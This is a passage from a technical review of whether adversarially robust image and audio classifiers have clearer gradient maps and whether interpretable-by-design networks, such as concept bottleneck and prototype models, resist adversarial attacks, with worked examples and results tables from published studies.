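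Adversarial training is therefore not the only source of the effect. However, Kaur and colleagues followed the mean gradient over 20 noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad also averages gradients over noisy copies, and it can make an undefended network's maps clearer too, so some of the clarity may come from the averaging itself.

### Internal features

Robustness also seems to affect a network's internal activations. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took two unrelated photographs, a source and a target, and adjusted the source until its activations in the layer just before the class scores resembled the target's. With an ordinary 50-layer network, the adjusted image usually still looked like the source, but with a network adversarially trained against ℓ2 attacks, it came to look like the target. The adversarially trained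 network gave this result from different starting images, and even for targets from classes that were not in its training data.

The robust network's resistance extends well beyond the small changes it was trained to withstand. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by limiting how much the image could differ from the source. The ordinary network's activations came close to the target's after a small change, while the robust network's did so only after changes far larger than those in its training.

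They also changed images to raise the activation of one unit at a time. The ordinary network produced mostly meaningless patterns. Units in the robust network produced recognisable concepts, and these stayed the same across different starting images. The same concepts appeared in the test photographs that activated those units most, which is a useful check because it does not depend on the visualisation method. Even so, a unit that produces a recognisable picture may also respond to unrelated things.

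### Measuring how realistic and informative the gradients are

Kim and colleagues used two kinds of measurement instead of judging gradient maps by eye. They adversarially trained small networks at several strengths on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing. They also trained a generative network to compress and reconstruct images. This kind of network reconstructs realistic images well and unrealistic ones badly, so the distance between an image and its reconstruction estimates how far the image lies from the set of realistic images, which researchers call the image manifold.

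On all three datasets, adversarial examples made for robust networks lay closer to the manifold than those made for ordinary networks, and stronger adversarial training brought them even closer. Because an ℓ2 attack moves the image along the loss gradient, this suggests that the gradients of robust networks point towards more realistic images.

The second measurement used Remove and Retrain and Keep and Retrain on CIFAR-10 to test whether the maps rank informative pixels first. Both scores rose with the strength of adversarial training and fell as accuracy on ordinary images rose, except for the Keep and Retrain scores of plain gradients from networks trained against ℓ2 attacks. Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks lost less accuracy for a given ability to pick out important pixels, while those trained against ℓ∞ attacks lost less for a given ability to pick out unimportant ones.

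### Robustness to unrealistic changes

The reconstruction results fit the tilted boundaries that Kim and colleagues proposed. A closely related explanation is off-manifold robustness, which means resistance to changes that take an image off the manifold. Suppose horses and deer differ along a direction *u*, and real images hardly vary along another direction *v*. Training data barely constrain how a network responds to *v*, so an ordinary network might compute the score *u* + 10*v*. The second term barely changes the score from one real image to another, because *v* is nearly constant, but it dominates the gradient. Drawn as a picture, the gradient looks like noise, because real images hardly vary that way.

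An attacker who can move the input by an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 can change this score by about 1, almost entirely through *v*. If training removes the dependence on *v*, the same attacker can change the score by only 0.1, and accuracy on real images barely falls. The gradient then lies along *u*, so it looks like the difference between a deer and a horse. Very strong training might suppress *u* as well. That could explain why the network trained with an ℓ2 limit of 3 produced more persuasive changes than the one trained with a limit of 10 in Gaziv and colleagues' study of people.

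This explains why a robust network would have a clear map, but a network with a clear map is not necessarily robust. A network that ignores *v* has a clear map, but it may still be easy to fool if some horses lie very close to the boundary along *u*. An attacker can push an image across a boundary 0.05 away, however sensible the gradient looks. An aligned gradient means that the locally steepest way to another class leads through realistic images, but it does not determine how far away that class is.

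### Alignment in linear models

Etmann and colleagues found a case in which clear maps and robustness are exactly the same thing. Consider a linear classifier with two classes that decides by the sign of a weighted sum ⟨*x*, *z*⟩, where *x* is the image and *z* the weights. Its boundary is the set of images for which the sum is zero. The ℓ2 distance from *x* to that boundary is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{|\langle x,z\rangle|}{\|z\|}$$

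The gradient of the sum is *z*, so the distance formula also gives the alignment between the image and its gradient map. For a two-pixel image (3, 4), weights of (0.6, 0.8) have the same pattern as the image, and the alignment and the distance are both 5. Weights of (1, 0) match the image less well, and both values are 3.

Adding a constant to the sum means the alignment no longer equals the distance to the boundary. With weights of (0.6, 0.8) and a constant of −4.9, the alignment is still 5, since the gradient has not changed, but the distance to the boundary is only 0.1. A tiny change can therefore flip the label even though the map matches the image perfectly.

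Neural networks have many such constants, known as biases. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the brightness of an image doubles every score, and a version of the linear result still holds. For networks with biases, Etmann and colleagues proved a weaker relation:

$$\tilde\rho(x)\;\le\;\alpha^\dagger(x)+\frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}$$

Here ρ̃ is the first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, calculated as the margin divided by the length of its gradient. The vector *g*† is the gradient of the difference between the scores of the predicted class and the closest competing class, α† is the alignment of the image with *g*†, and β† is the biases' contribution to the score difference. Most people use the map of a single class score instead, which adds another error term that grows with the angle between that map and *g*†.

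The right-hand side is the upper limit that Chan and colleagues cited in support of JARN. A network with poor alignment and small biases cannot have a high ρ̃, so the theorem supports the claim that robust networks have aligned maps, but not that aligned maps make networks robust.

### How well the linear theory fits real networks

Etmann and colleagues tested the relation on their sixteen MNIST networks and on a 50-layer ImageNet network fine-tuned at seven strengths of the gradient penalty. They attacked 1,000 images per network. On ImageNet, median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the nearest adversarial example. On MNIST, it rose at first and then levelled off.

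For single images, the results differed more sharply between MNIST and ImageNet. In the plotted MNIST example, images that aligned better with their gradient maps were also further from the decision boundary. None of the ImageNet networks showed this correlation, so the alignment of one photograph's map did not indicate how easily an attacker could change that photograph's label.

The averages can still rise together on ImageNet. The gradient there pointed against the image about as often as along it, and the alignment measure ignores the sign. An increase in median alignment therefore means that the values spread further from zero in both directions, which differs from the intuitive idea that the map looks more and more like the photograph.

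Etmann and colleagues attribute the differences to nonlinearity. As the penalty grew on ImageNet, alignment's share of the right-hand side of the inequality rose from under 55% to almost 85%. They conjecture that the penalty made these networks closer to linear and so tightened the relation. The small MNIST network was already almost linear, and stronger penalties increased the share that came from the biases, at about the point where alignment stopped rising. All these networks used the same gradient penalty, so other defences might behave differently.

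### Why some robust networks have sparse maps

Sparsity is easier to define than resemblance to an image. The theorem that Lunk and colleagues proved for two-class networks with one hidden layer specifies which classifier their variant of ℓ∞ adversarial training approaches as the data grow and the attacks shrink. This classifier *f* has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such classifiers, minimises

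$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,d\mu(x)\;+\;\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

The first term is the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient over the data. The second measures the network's complexity and comes from weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. For example, the attack size might shrink as *n*^(−1/3), where *n* is the number of training images, giving 0.1 for 1,000 images and 0.01 for a million.

A two-pixel example shows why penalising the ℓ1 norm tends to produce sparse maps. A linear classifier must give a score of 1 to a pattern with values (1, 0.5). Weights of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) both do this. Their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 1.2, so an ℓ1 penalty is smaller for the sparse weights. Their ℓ2 norms are 1 and about 0.89, so an ℓ2 penalty is smaller for the weights that use both pixels. As in the first-order rule, the relevant norm is the dual of the one that limits the attack.

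The theorem only distinguishes between classifiers that tie for the lowest loss. With cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers use, no classifiers tie under the theorem's assumptions, because data can appear anywhere in the input space and the best score at each point is unique, so the gradient term cannot affect the limit. Evidence about practical networks has to come mainly from measurement.

Lunk and colleagues measured 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, with five training runs at each strength, and existing 50-layer networks on ImageNet. Training against stronger ℓ∞ attacks lowered the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient and put more of its values below fixed thresholds. The threshold counts are ambiguous, because shrinking an entire gradient also pushes more values below a threshold. They therefore used Hoyer sparsity as well, which ignores overall size. For a vector *g* with *d* values it is

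$$\frac{\sqrt d-\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}$$

Hoyer sparsity is 0 when all the gradient values have equal magnitude and 1 when only one is nonzero. It also rose with the strength of ℓ∞ training on both datasets. In networks with one hidden layer that distinguished frogs from ships, it was about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the variant in the theorem. Even in the robust networks, few gradient values were exactly zero.

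Training against ℓ2 attacks also made the CIFAR-10 networks more robust and reduced the ℓ1 norm of their gradients, but it did not raise their Hoyer sparsity, which even fell as the attacks grew stronger. Kim and colleagues had noticed by eye that ℓ∞ training gave sparse but discontinuous maps, while ℓ2 training gave smoother maps that were less sparse. Sparse maps therefore result from ℓ∞ training rather than from robustness in general.

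Using a photograph of a hummingbird, Lunk and colleagues also drew maps for the scores of "goldfish" and "tennis ball". These maps too were sparser and more structured in the adversarially trained networks. This is only one photograph, but a map can evidently be structured even when its class is not in the picture, which raises doubts about what the structure means.

The theory does not yet cover deep networks, more than two classes or standard adversarial training with the usual loss, and it requires weight decay about as strong as the attack term. Lunk and colleagues expect parts of it to extend to some deeper networks. They also cite a 2026 analysis by Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, who found that adversarial training made maps sparser and more stable when the input changed, but could make them less stable on the output side. If output-side stability compares the change in a map with the change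 in the network's scores, this is unsurprising, because robust networks' scores change little and even a small change in the map is relatively large.

### Whether the marked pixels predict the label

A map can be sparse and realistic and still mark the wrong pixels. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, devised a test that they call DiffROAR:

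1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients.
2. Make one dataset that keeps only the top-ranked pixels, say the top 10%, and another that keeps only the bottom 10%.
3. Train a new network on each dataset.
4. Subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

A positive result means that pixels with large gradients predict the label better than pixels with small ones. A random ranking gives zero on average.

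For ordinary residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels, meaning that the pixels the maps ranked lowest were more useful than those ranked highest. The maps of adversarially trained networks gave positive results, and stronger training attacks increased the difference. Results varied more for simpler, fully connected networks. On house numbers, even the ordinary network's map gave positive results, though the robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher when 10% of the pixels were kept. On pictures of clothing, the ordinary network's map was no better than a random ranking at most settings.

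This is stronger evidence than pictures, because a map cannot do well just by looking neat. But the kept pixels form a shape, so if a robust network's map traces the outline of a horse, a new network can learn from the outline even if the values inside it carry little information. The test also measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may differ from how the original network used them.

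### A dataset with a known answer

Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the useful pixels were. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a fixed square pattern that doesn't affect the label. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions.

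The ordinary networks' maps nonetheless highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' maps highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues fixed the digit at the top of every image, the ordinary networks' maps also became clear. They concluded that an ordinary network's map for one image also highlights places where the useful features appear in other images, an effect they call feature leakage.

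They proved that this can happen in a simplified setting. In its simplest form, each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the label, and the rest are zero. A very wide network with one hidden layer can separate the two classes with the largest possible margin and still have a gradient that is equally large at all five positions that could carry the signal, and zero at the last five. In experiments, an ordinary network behaved this way, while the gradient of a network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.35 highlighted only the position that carried the signal.

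However, the ordinary map may still be right about the network. Since the digit can appear in either block, the network has to respond to evidence in both, and a small change to the square pattern could plausibly affect its score. If so, the map explains the current prediction poorly but accurately shows an attacker where the network is sensitive. Adversarial training reduces the response to weak evidence in the block without the digit, which makes the network harder to fool and its map clearer.

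### Twelve networks and nine kinds of map

The plain gradient is only one way to explain a prediction. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared nine explanation methods on twelve ImageNet networks. Ten of the networks were ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five architectures. The other two were trained with AdvProp, which uses both ordinary and adversarial images.

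The nine methods fall into three groups. Gradient methods include the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which estimates how much each pixel contributes when other pixels are present or absent. The second group, which includes CAM and Grad-CAM, produces class activation maps. Perturbation methods, such as RISE and LIME, hide parts of the image.

For their main comparison, Nourelahi and colleagues used 2,000 photographs that both versions of an architecture labelled correctly, each with a hand-drawn box around the object. In the pointing test, a map succeeds if its strongest pixel lies inside the box. In the stricter localisation test, a computer draws a box from the map, and the area the two boxes share must exceed half the area they cover together. The table shows the success rates for the 50-layer architecture.

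| Method | Pointing, ordinary | Pointing, robust | Localisation, ordinary | Localisation, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 64.50 | 86.15 | 36.45 | 54.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.30 | 86.65 | 40.55 | 51.35 |
| SHAP | 74.05 | 87.35 | 36.25 | 52.15 |
| Grad-CAM | 91.95 | 91.95 | 66.10 | 67.15 |
| RISE | 93.20 | 92.05 | 52.60 | 65.75 |
| LIME | 81.05 | 78.80 | 45.50 | 46.95 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 72.70 | 63.95 | 33.45 | 30.85 |
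| Extremal Perturbation | 91.25 | 90.15 | 58.00 | 57.90 |

Robust training greatly improved the three gradient methods, made almost no difference to Grad-CAM, and had mixed effects on the perturbation methods. Across all five architectures, only the gradient methods differed significantly between ordinary and robust networks. The gradient methods did not always improve, however. In AlexNet, an older architecture, robust training lowered the localisation score of Integrated Gradients from 43.90% to 36.70%.

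Grad-CAM on the ordinary network also beat the plain gradient on the robust network in both tests. Someone who wants to locate the object can therefore use Grad-CAM and keep the ordinary network's accuracy, which was 76% on unaltered images, compared with 56% for the robust network. The advantage of robust networks seems to be specific to explanations based on input gradients.

Both tests assume that a good map marks the object. If a network recognises a hummingbird by its feeder, an accurate map should mark the feeder, but that map would fail both tests. Robust networks might score better because they rely more on the object, because their maps show more accurately what they rely on, or both.

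### Scores that depend on confidence

Two other popular tests gave contradictory results. Deletion removes a map's highest-ranked pixels, a few at a time, and records how quickly the network's probability for the class falls. Insertion adds them to a blank image and records how quickly the probability rises. Robust networks did better on deletion with every method, and ordinary networks did better on insertion.

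Nourelahi and colleagues found that both scores largely reflect the network's confidence. Robust networks were less confident by a factor of about 1.8. A network that starts at a probability of 0.5 has less area under its curve than one that starts at 0.9, whichever pixels are removed. A smaller area is a better score on deletion but a worse one on insertion. Across the networks, average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with average deletion score. These tests therefore cannot fairly compare the maps of ordinary and robust networks, and a study that used only deletion would have found a large and misleading advantage for robust networks.

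The AdvProp networks' robustness needs a better test before their results can count as further evidence against the link. Under a seven-step PGD attack with an ℓ2 limit of 3, they had 69% and 74% accuracy, compared with 36% for the 50-layer network trained only on adversarial examples. Their plain gradients passed the pointing test on 76% and 73% of images, compared with 86% for that network. If the accuracies are right, the most robust networks did not have the best maps. But the accuracies may be too high, because the attack lowered them by only 3 to 8 points, compared with 20 for the other network, and Nourelahi and colleagues did not use a stronger attack.

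None of these experiments asked people to use the maps. Nourelahi and colleagues acknowledge that measuring whether maps help people do a task would be one of the most objective tests, but say that testing every combination of network and method this way would have cost too much. Gaziv and colleagues' participants responded to altered photographs. Their responses are evidence about what robust networks are sensitive to, not about whether the networks' maps help anyone predict or correct a decision.

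### Why the converse does not establish the claim

Even if all of this evidence holds up and nearly every robust network has a clear gradient map, it would not follow that most networks with clear maps are robust. The table shows 100 invented networks.

| | Clear map | Noisy map |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 18 | 2 |
| Not robust | 32 | 48 |

Of the 20 robust networks, 18 (90%) have clear maps. But only 18 of the 50 networks with clear maps (36%) are robust, so a clear map doesn't reliably show that a network is robust. It is still a useful hint, since only 4% of the networks with noisy maps are robust.

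Some vulnerable networks have clear gradient maps. *Ensemble everything everywhere* presents one, and Srinivas and Fleuret's construction can give a vulnerable classifier almost any score map without changing its predictions. The ordinary networks that Shah and colleagues trained with the digit always at the top are probably also examples. Their maps were clear because the digit never moved. Shah and colleagues did not attack these networks, but nothing in the training protected them.

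Most experiments compare ordinary networks, which are vulnerable and have noisy gradient maps, with adversarially trained ones, which are robust and have clear maps. In such a sample, almost every robust network has a clear map and almost every network with a clear map is robust, so the data seem to support both statements equally well. Testing the two statements separately requires networks whose maps are clear for some reason other than robustness, and most experiments leave these out.

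Even a complete count of clear maps from robust networks would not show whether training vulnerable networks for clear maps would make them robust. Etmann and colleagues suggested rewarding alignment during training, but warned that their proposed formula would also penalise the size of the gradient, so it would be hard to tell which effect caused any gain in robustness. Experiments that reward particular gradient directions, such as those by Ganz and colleagues, test directly whether such training improves robustness.

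## Networks built to be interpretable, under attack

Most of the explanations tested so far come from the input gradient, which attackers also use. Networks built to be interpretable explain their predictions in other ways. If interpretability by itself makes networks robust, these networks should resist attack better than ordinary ones.

### How these networks choose a label

Suppose a concept bottleneck model has to tell hawks from cranes. One part of the network looks at the photograph and estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the bird has a curved beak (0.9) and long legs (0.2). A linear layer then computes the label from those two numbers alone:

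- hawk: 3 × beak − 2 × legs = 2.3
- crane: 4 × legs − beak = −0.1

The network answers "hawk", and a person can see why. Real models use more concepts, often over a hundred.

An attacker can change the label or corrupt the explanation. If small changes to the pixels move the beak estimate to 0.71 and the legs estimate to 0.48, "hawk" scores 1.17 and "crane" scores 1.21, so the label changes to "crane". But if a concept counts as present above 0.5, the explanation is still "curved beak, no long legs". If the attacker instead moves the estimates to 0.45 and 0, the curved beak disappears from the explanation, but "hawk" still wins by 1.35 to −0.45. An ordinary network has no named concepts to corrupt, so attacks on the explanation can't be used to test which design is more robust in the usual sense.

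*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes models that loosen the concept bottleneck by adding a connection that lets information bypass the concepts. An attacker could change the predicted label through that connection without changing the predicted concepts.

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with learned examples. One patch might match a stored hawk's head with a similarity of 0.9 and another a hawk's wing with 0.6, while the best matches for a crane's head and wing are 0.3 and 0.4. Adding these similarities gives 1.5 for "hawk" and 0.7 for "crane". But the network compares its internal encodings of the patches, so an attacker who alters the encoding can make a hawk's head match a crane's.

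In both designs, an ordinary neural network still turns the pixels into concepts or encodings, and an attacker can follow its gradients as usual.

### Predicting emotion in film music

*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) tested the idea on networks that predict experts' ratings of film music on eight scales, such as anger, tenderness and tension. The data were 360 excerpts from 110 soundtracks. The networks received each excerpt as a spectrogram, a picture of how a sound's frequencies change over time.

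One convolutional network predicted the emotions directly. The concept bottleneck model first predicted seven qualities that musicians had rated, including melodiousness, dissonance and rhythmic complexity, then used a linear layer to compute the emotions from them. A third network had the same seven-unit bottleneck but was not trained on the musicians' ratings, so its units had no assigned meaning. Hoedt and colleagues also adversarially trained the two networks without named concepts. They trained every version ten times.

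Their attack used up to 1,000 gradient steps to increase the squared error of the emotion predictions, changing each value of the spectrogram by at most 0.001. They measured robustness by how much the mean absolute error rose, and plotted the results.

| Network | Correlation with ratings before attack | Error before attack | Rise in error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.73 | 0.10 | Large |
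| Unnamed bottleneck | 0.70 | 0.11 | Large |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.67 | 0.11 | Much smaller |
| Direct, adversarially trained | 0.67 | 0.10 | Much smaller |
| Unnamed bottleneck, adversarially trained | 0.66 | 0.10 | Much smaller |

The concept model was about as robust as the adversarially trained networks, although it was not trained on adversarial examples. The advantage varied by emotion. For anger and energy, the networks' predictions under attack looked more alike.

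This is the most favourable result for the claim among networks interpretable by design, but the attack was not very thorough. Its step size was 0.002, twice the allowed change, so every step pushed each value to one end of its range. The attack can therefore jump back and forth without finding the worst change. Hoedt and colleagues chose the settings by a search on validation data, but they did not report a gradient-free attack or one transferred from another network. Their significance test also appears to treat 360 results, from 36 test excerpts and ten training runs, as independent, which would overstate the certainty.

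The networks' training data differed too. The concept model learned from 5,000 recordings rated by musicians, while the others learned only from the soundtrack excerpts. The more varied data might have made the concept model more robust even if the labels had not described musical qualities. Hoedt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model on one task, and they did not check whether the predicted musical qualities stayed correct under attack.

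### Corrupting the concepts while the label stands

In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) attacked the explanations directly. Their attacks had to remove concepts, add false ones or do both without changing the predicted label. In a knee X-ray, for example, such an attack could falsely add severe bone spurs to the network's explanation without changing its overall grade for the joint. A doctor who relied on the explanation might recommend needless treatment.

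They drew 500 test examples from each of three collections and skipped those where the network's label was wrong or its concepts were too inaccurate. The table shows how often the attack removed a concept or, for the X-rays, greatly changed its value.

| Training | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and labels together | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Concepts first, then labels | 44% | 56% | 54% |
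| Together, with adversarial training on concepts | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Both stages, with adversarial training on concepts | 18% | 23% | 1% |

The networks in the last row learned only the concepts for the first half of training, then the concepts and labels together.

Sinha and colleagues argue that training concepts and labels together makes the concepts more vulnerable, because the concepts can pick up accidental correlations with the label. The removal results fit this argument, but the results of an attack meant to disrupt all the X-ray concepts at once do not. It changed the concept values by 1.06 on average in the network that learned concepts first, compared with 0.57 in the one that learned both together.

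Naming the concepts did not protect them from attack, but adversarial training helped a great deal. A strict bottleneck computes the label from the concept scores alone, so an attack that leaves the scores unchanged cannot change the label. Boopathy and colleagues' theorem about stable explanation maps rests on similar reasoning. But robust labels do not guarantee robust concepts, since many sets of concept scores lead to the same label.

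### Fooling the label

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, argues that the concept layer gives attackers a new target. When the label layer is linear, the smallest change in concept scores that flips the label is the margin divided by the length of its gradient. The hawk's margin is 2.4 and its gradient is (4, −6), so this distance is 2.4/√52, or about 0.33. Sridhar trained a model with 312 concepts to recognise 15 bird species and found an average distance of 0.46. A training penalty for small distances raised the average to 14.3, while accuracy fell from 72.2% to 70.2%.

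Sridhar's abstract reports a distance of over 4,200 and an accuracy loss of at most 2.2%, but those figures come from different settings. At a distance of 4,250, accuracy was 61.6%. An attacker also could not cover that distance, taken at face value. Every concept score lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of 312 scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart.

Two images can be close together even when their concept scores are far apart. Sridhar proves that the pixel distance must be at least the concept distance divided by *L*, the greatest rate at which concept scores can change with pixels. If *L* is 1,000, a concept distance of 14.3 guarantees a pixel distance of only 0.0143. The penalty acts on the label layer and does not directly reduce *L*. Sridhar shows two photographs where the penalised model withstands changes that fool the original. The experiments show that a concept model can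 be fragile, but they do not compare either model with an ordinary network, so they do not show that interpretability causes the fragility.

Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, found that concept bottleneck models were more robust than standard convolutional networks, especially when the models learned concepts first and labels afterwards. They attribute the gains in robustness to the bottleneck filtering out inessential information. According to Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, these gains appeared under weak to moderate attacks.

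Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to explain why studies of concept models disagree. They took a 50-layer network and a version of it with a concept layer added afterwards, so both used the same features. They generated pictures of birds with a separate generator network, which turns a list of random numbers into an image and has its own adjustable concepts. Their attacker could alter either the random numbers, which changes the picture smoothly, or the generator's concepts.

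| What the attacker altered | Size of change | Ordinary network's accuracy | Concept model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Random numbers | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

The concept model did better when the attacker altered the random numbers and worse when the attacker altered the concepts. Some failures in the lower half of the table may not be mistakes. If an attacker changes a bird's wing colour, the picture may now show another species, but the test counts any new label as an error.

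Random changes gave a different ranking. On the bird pictures, the concept model changed its label slightly more often than the ordinary network at every strength tested, though only one of the nine differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Changing the underlying network could also reverse the result. On an object-recognition task with several similar classes, the concept model was steadier than the ordinary network when both used the 50-layer network, but less steady with a 161-layer one.

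Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested PixPNet, a prototype network, with random changes. PixPNet changed its label more often than the ordinary network in all four settings, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. None of these tests limits how much each pixel can change, and the researchers say the tests do not replace standard adversarial tests.

### Correcting mistaken attributes

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, improved the step from concepts to label. In a neural probabilistic circuit, a neural network estimates concepts such as colour and shape. A probabilistic model then calculates how likely each label is given each combination of concepts, and weights each combination by its estimated probability.

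Chen and Zhao describe a no-entry sign as red, circular and marked with a slash. If the network gives each attribute a probability of 0.9, the combination of all three gets 0.9³, or about 0.73. An attacker who cuts "red" to 0.1 reduces this to about 0.08. Most of the probability moves to circles with a slash in some other colour, which may match no known sign and so barely support "no entry".

Chen and Zhao's robust version also counts combinations that are close to the correct one. If it tolerates one wrong attribute, the weight behind "no entry" falls only from 0.97 to 0.83 in this example. Like an error-correcting code, the method can tolerate (*d* − 1)/2 wrong attributes, rounded down, when the valid combinations for different labels differ in at least *d* attributes.

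In one test, each image contained five handwritten digits, and the network had to give their sum. When an attacker targeted one digit and could shift each pixel by up to 0.11, the original circuit's accuracy fell below 40%, while the robust version stayed above 80%. But Chen and Zhao had restricted the images so that combinations with different sums differed in all five digits, so reading a single digit correctly was enough to determine the sum.

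The robust version's advantage tended to shrink when the attacker targeted more digits than that version could correct. It also shrank on traffic signs, where attacking one attribute often disturbed others. Adversarially training the attribute network reduced that problem.

Chen and Zhao also prove that, by a standard measure of distance, the original circuit's final probabilities cannot change more than its attribute probabilities do. The probabilistic model therefore adds no weakness of its own, but it cannot make the attribute network robust. Their attacks targeted the attributes rather than the final label, so a stronger test would attack the whole system directly. The gain from error correction comes from redundancy, and it would be just as large if the attributes were arbitrary codes that people couldn't read.

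### Sparse networks and lateral inhibition

Another approach limits how many units can be active at once. In *TopKConv*, Eigen and Sadovnik (2021) propose that more interpretable networks should be more robust because they can rely on features that people understand. Their method reduces the number of channels that a convolutional network uses to build each feature map, and they combine it with a similar earlier method for the fully connected layers. Räuker and colleagues cite the result as evidence that lateral inhibition, in which active units suppress their neighbours, improves both interpretability and robustness.

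Eigen and Sadovnik report a significant gain in accuracy under attack, without adversarial training and with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Their abstract does not name the attacks or give the size of the changes, so the gain is weak evidence of how the network would perform under AutoAttack. Sparsity might also help by removing redundant routes through the network, whether or not people can understand the routes that remain.

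*LCANets* (2022) likewise reports that competition between neighbouring units improves robustness to corrupted images and attacks. Its motivation was the sparse activity of the visual cortex, not interpretability.

*ConwayNet* (2026) examines lateral inhibition and saliency maps together. On handwritten characters, a network with lateral inhibition placed 1% of its saliency on the distant background, compared with 13% for a plain network. When random noise was added to that background, the network with lateral inhibition was 98.2% accurate and the plain network 86.2%. However, untrained networks already had partly focused maps, and *ConwayNet* attributes the maps to sensitivity built into lateral inhibition, "not what the network relies on". Random background noise is also a much weaker test than an attack.

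*Top-GAP* (2024) used stronger tests on a network trained to use a smaller area of the image. It reports robustness close to that of adversarially trained networks under 50-step PGD and the gradient-free Square Attack, but only small gains on ImageNet. An attacker has fewer useful pixels to change when a network ignores most of the background, which could explain the gain even if the remaining features are hard to understand.

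### Readable features or just different ones?

Only some of these experiments can show whether an interpretable design is more robust than an ordinary one. Sinha and colleagues tested only concept models, as did Sridhar, and Chen and Zhao's main comparisons were with other concept models. Those models were at least well matched on unaltered images, where all had accuracy above 98%, and they had similar attribute networks.

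Zhang, Hu and colleagues matched the networks most closely, using the same underlying features and keeping only pictures that both models labelled the same way, and their results were mixed. In the music study, the concept model was slightly less accurate before the attack than the undefended networks, but about as accurate as the adversarially trained ones. The concept model was the same size as the unnamed bottleneck.

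The unnamed bottleneck also had seven units and was easy to fool, so the bottleneck's shape was not enough to make the network robust. But this bottleneck hardly restricted the network, because its seven units fed straight into a linear layer with only eight outputs, and two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. Fewer features might still bring robustness, since the comparison did not test a much narrower bottleneck.

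Readable units do not themselves protect the label. Suppose the trained concept model's seven scores are replaced with seven different mixtures of them, such as melodiousness plus half of dissonance. If the mixtures lose no information, the final layer can be adjusted to undo them exactly, because it is linear. The new network then gives the same answer to every recording, so it is exactly as robust, although its units no longer have clear meanings.

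A defender of the claim could reply that the mixed network is robust because it still relies on melody, dissonance and rhythm. Researchers could test this by training the bottleneck on the same 5,000 recordings with seven targets that are equally easy to predict but mean nothing to musicians. If that network resisted attack just as well, the extra training would explain the gain better than the musical concepts would.

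## Explanations from inside the network: non-robust features and superposition

Robust networks tend to have clear gradient maps, but training for clear maps has not reliably made networks robust. Researchers have proposed two causes inside the network that might affect both robustness and the clarity of the maps. Networks may rely on patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see, or they may store more features than they have neurons, so that the features overlap.

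### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, with an average of zero over the data. Suppose there are two classes, with labels *y* of +1 and −1. A feature is useful if *y* times *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has lowered it as far as the threat model allows:

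$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is a useful non-robust feature. Ordinary training does not penalise such features. If a faint texture predicts "cat" as well as pointed ears do, using either lowers the loss equally.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features:

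1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class and changed the image very slightly until the network gave it that label.
3. They relabelled the image with the target class, so that a picture that still looked like a cat might now carry the label "deer".
4. They trained a new network on the relabelled images.
5. They tested the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

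| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on an ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because, if every cat is labelled "deer", a network that learns from visible shapes will call real cats deer. The new network still labelled 43.7% of real CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

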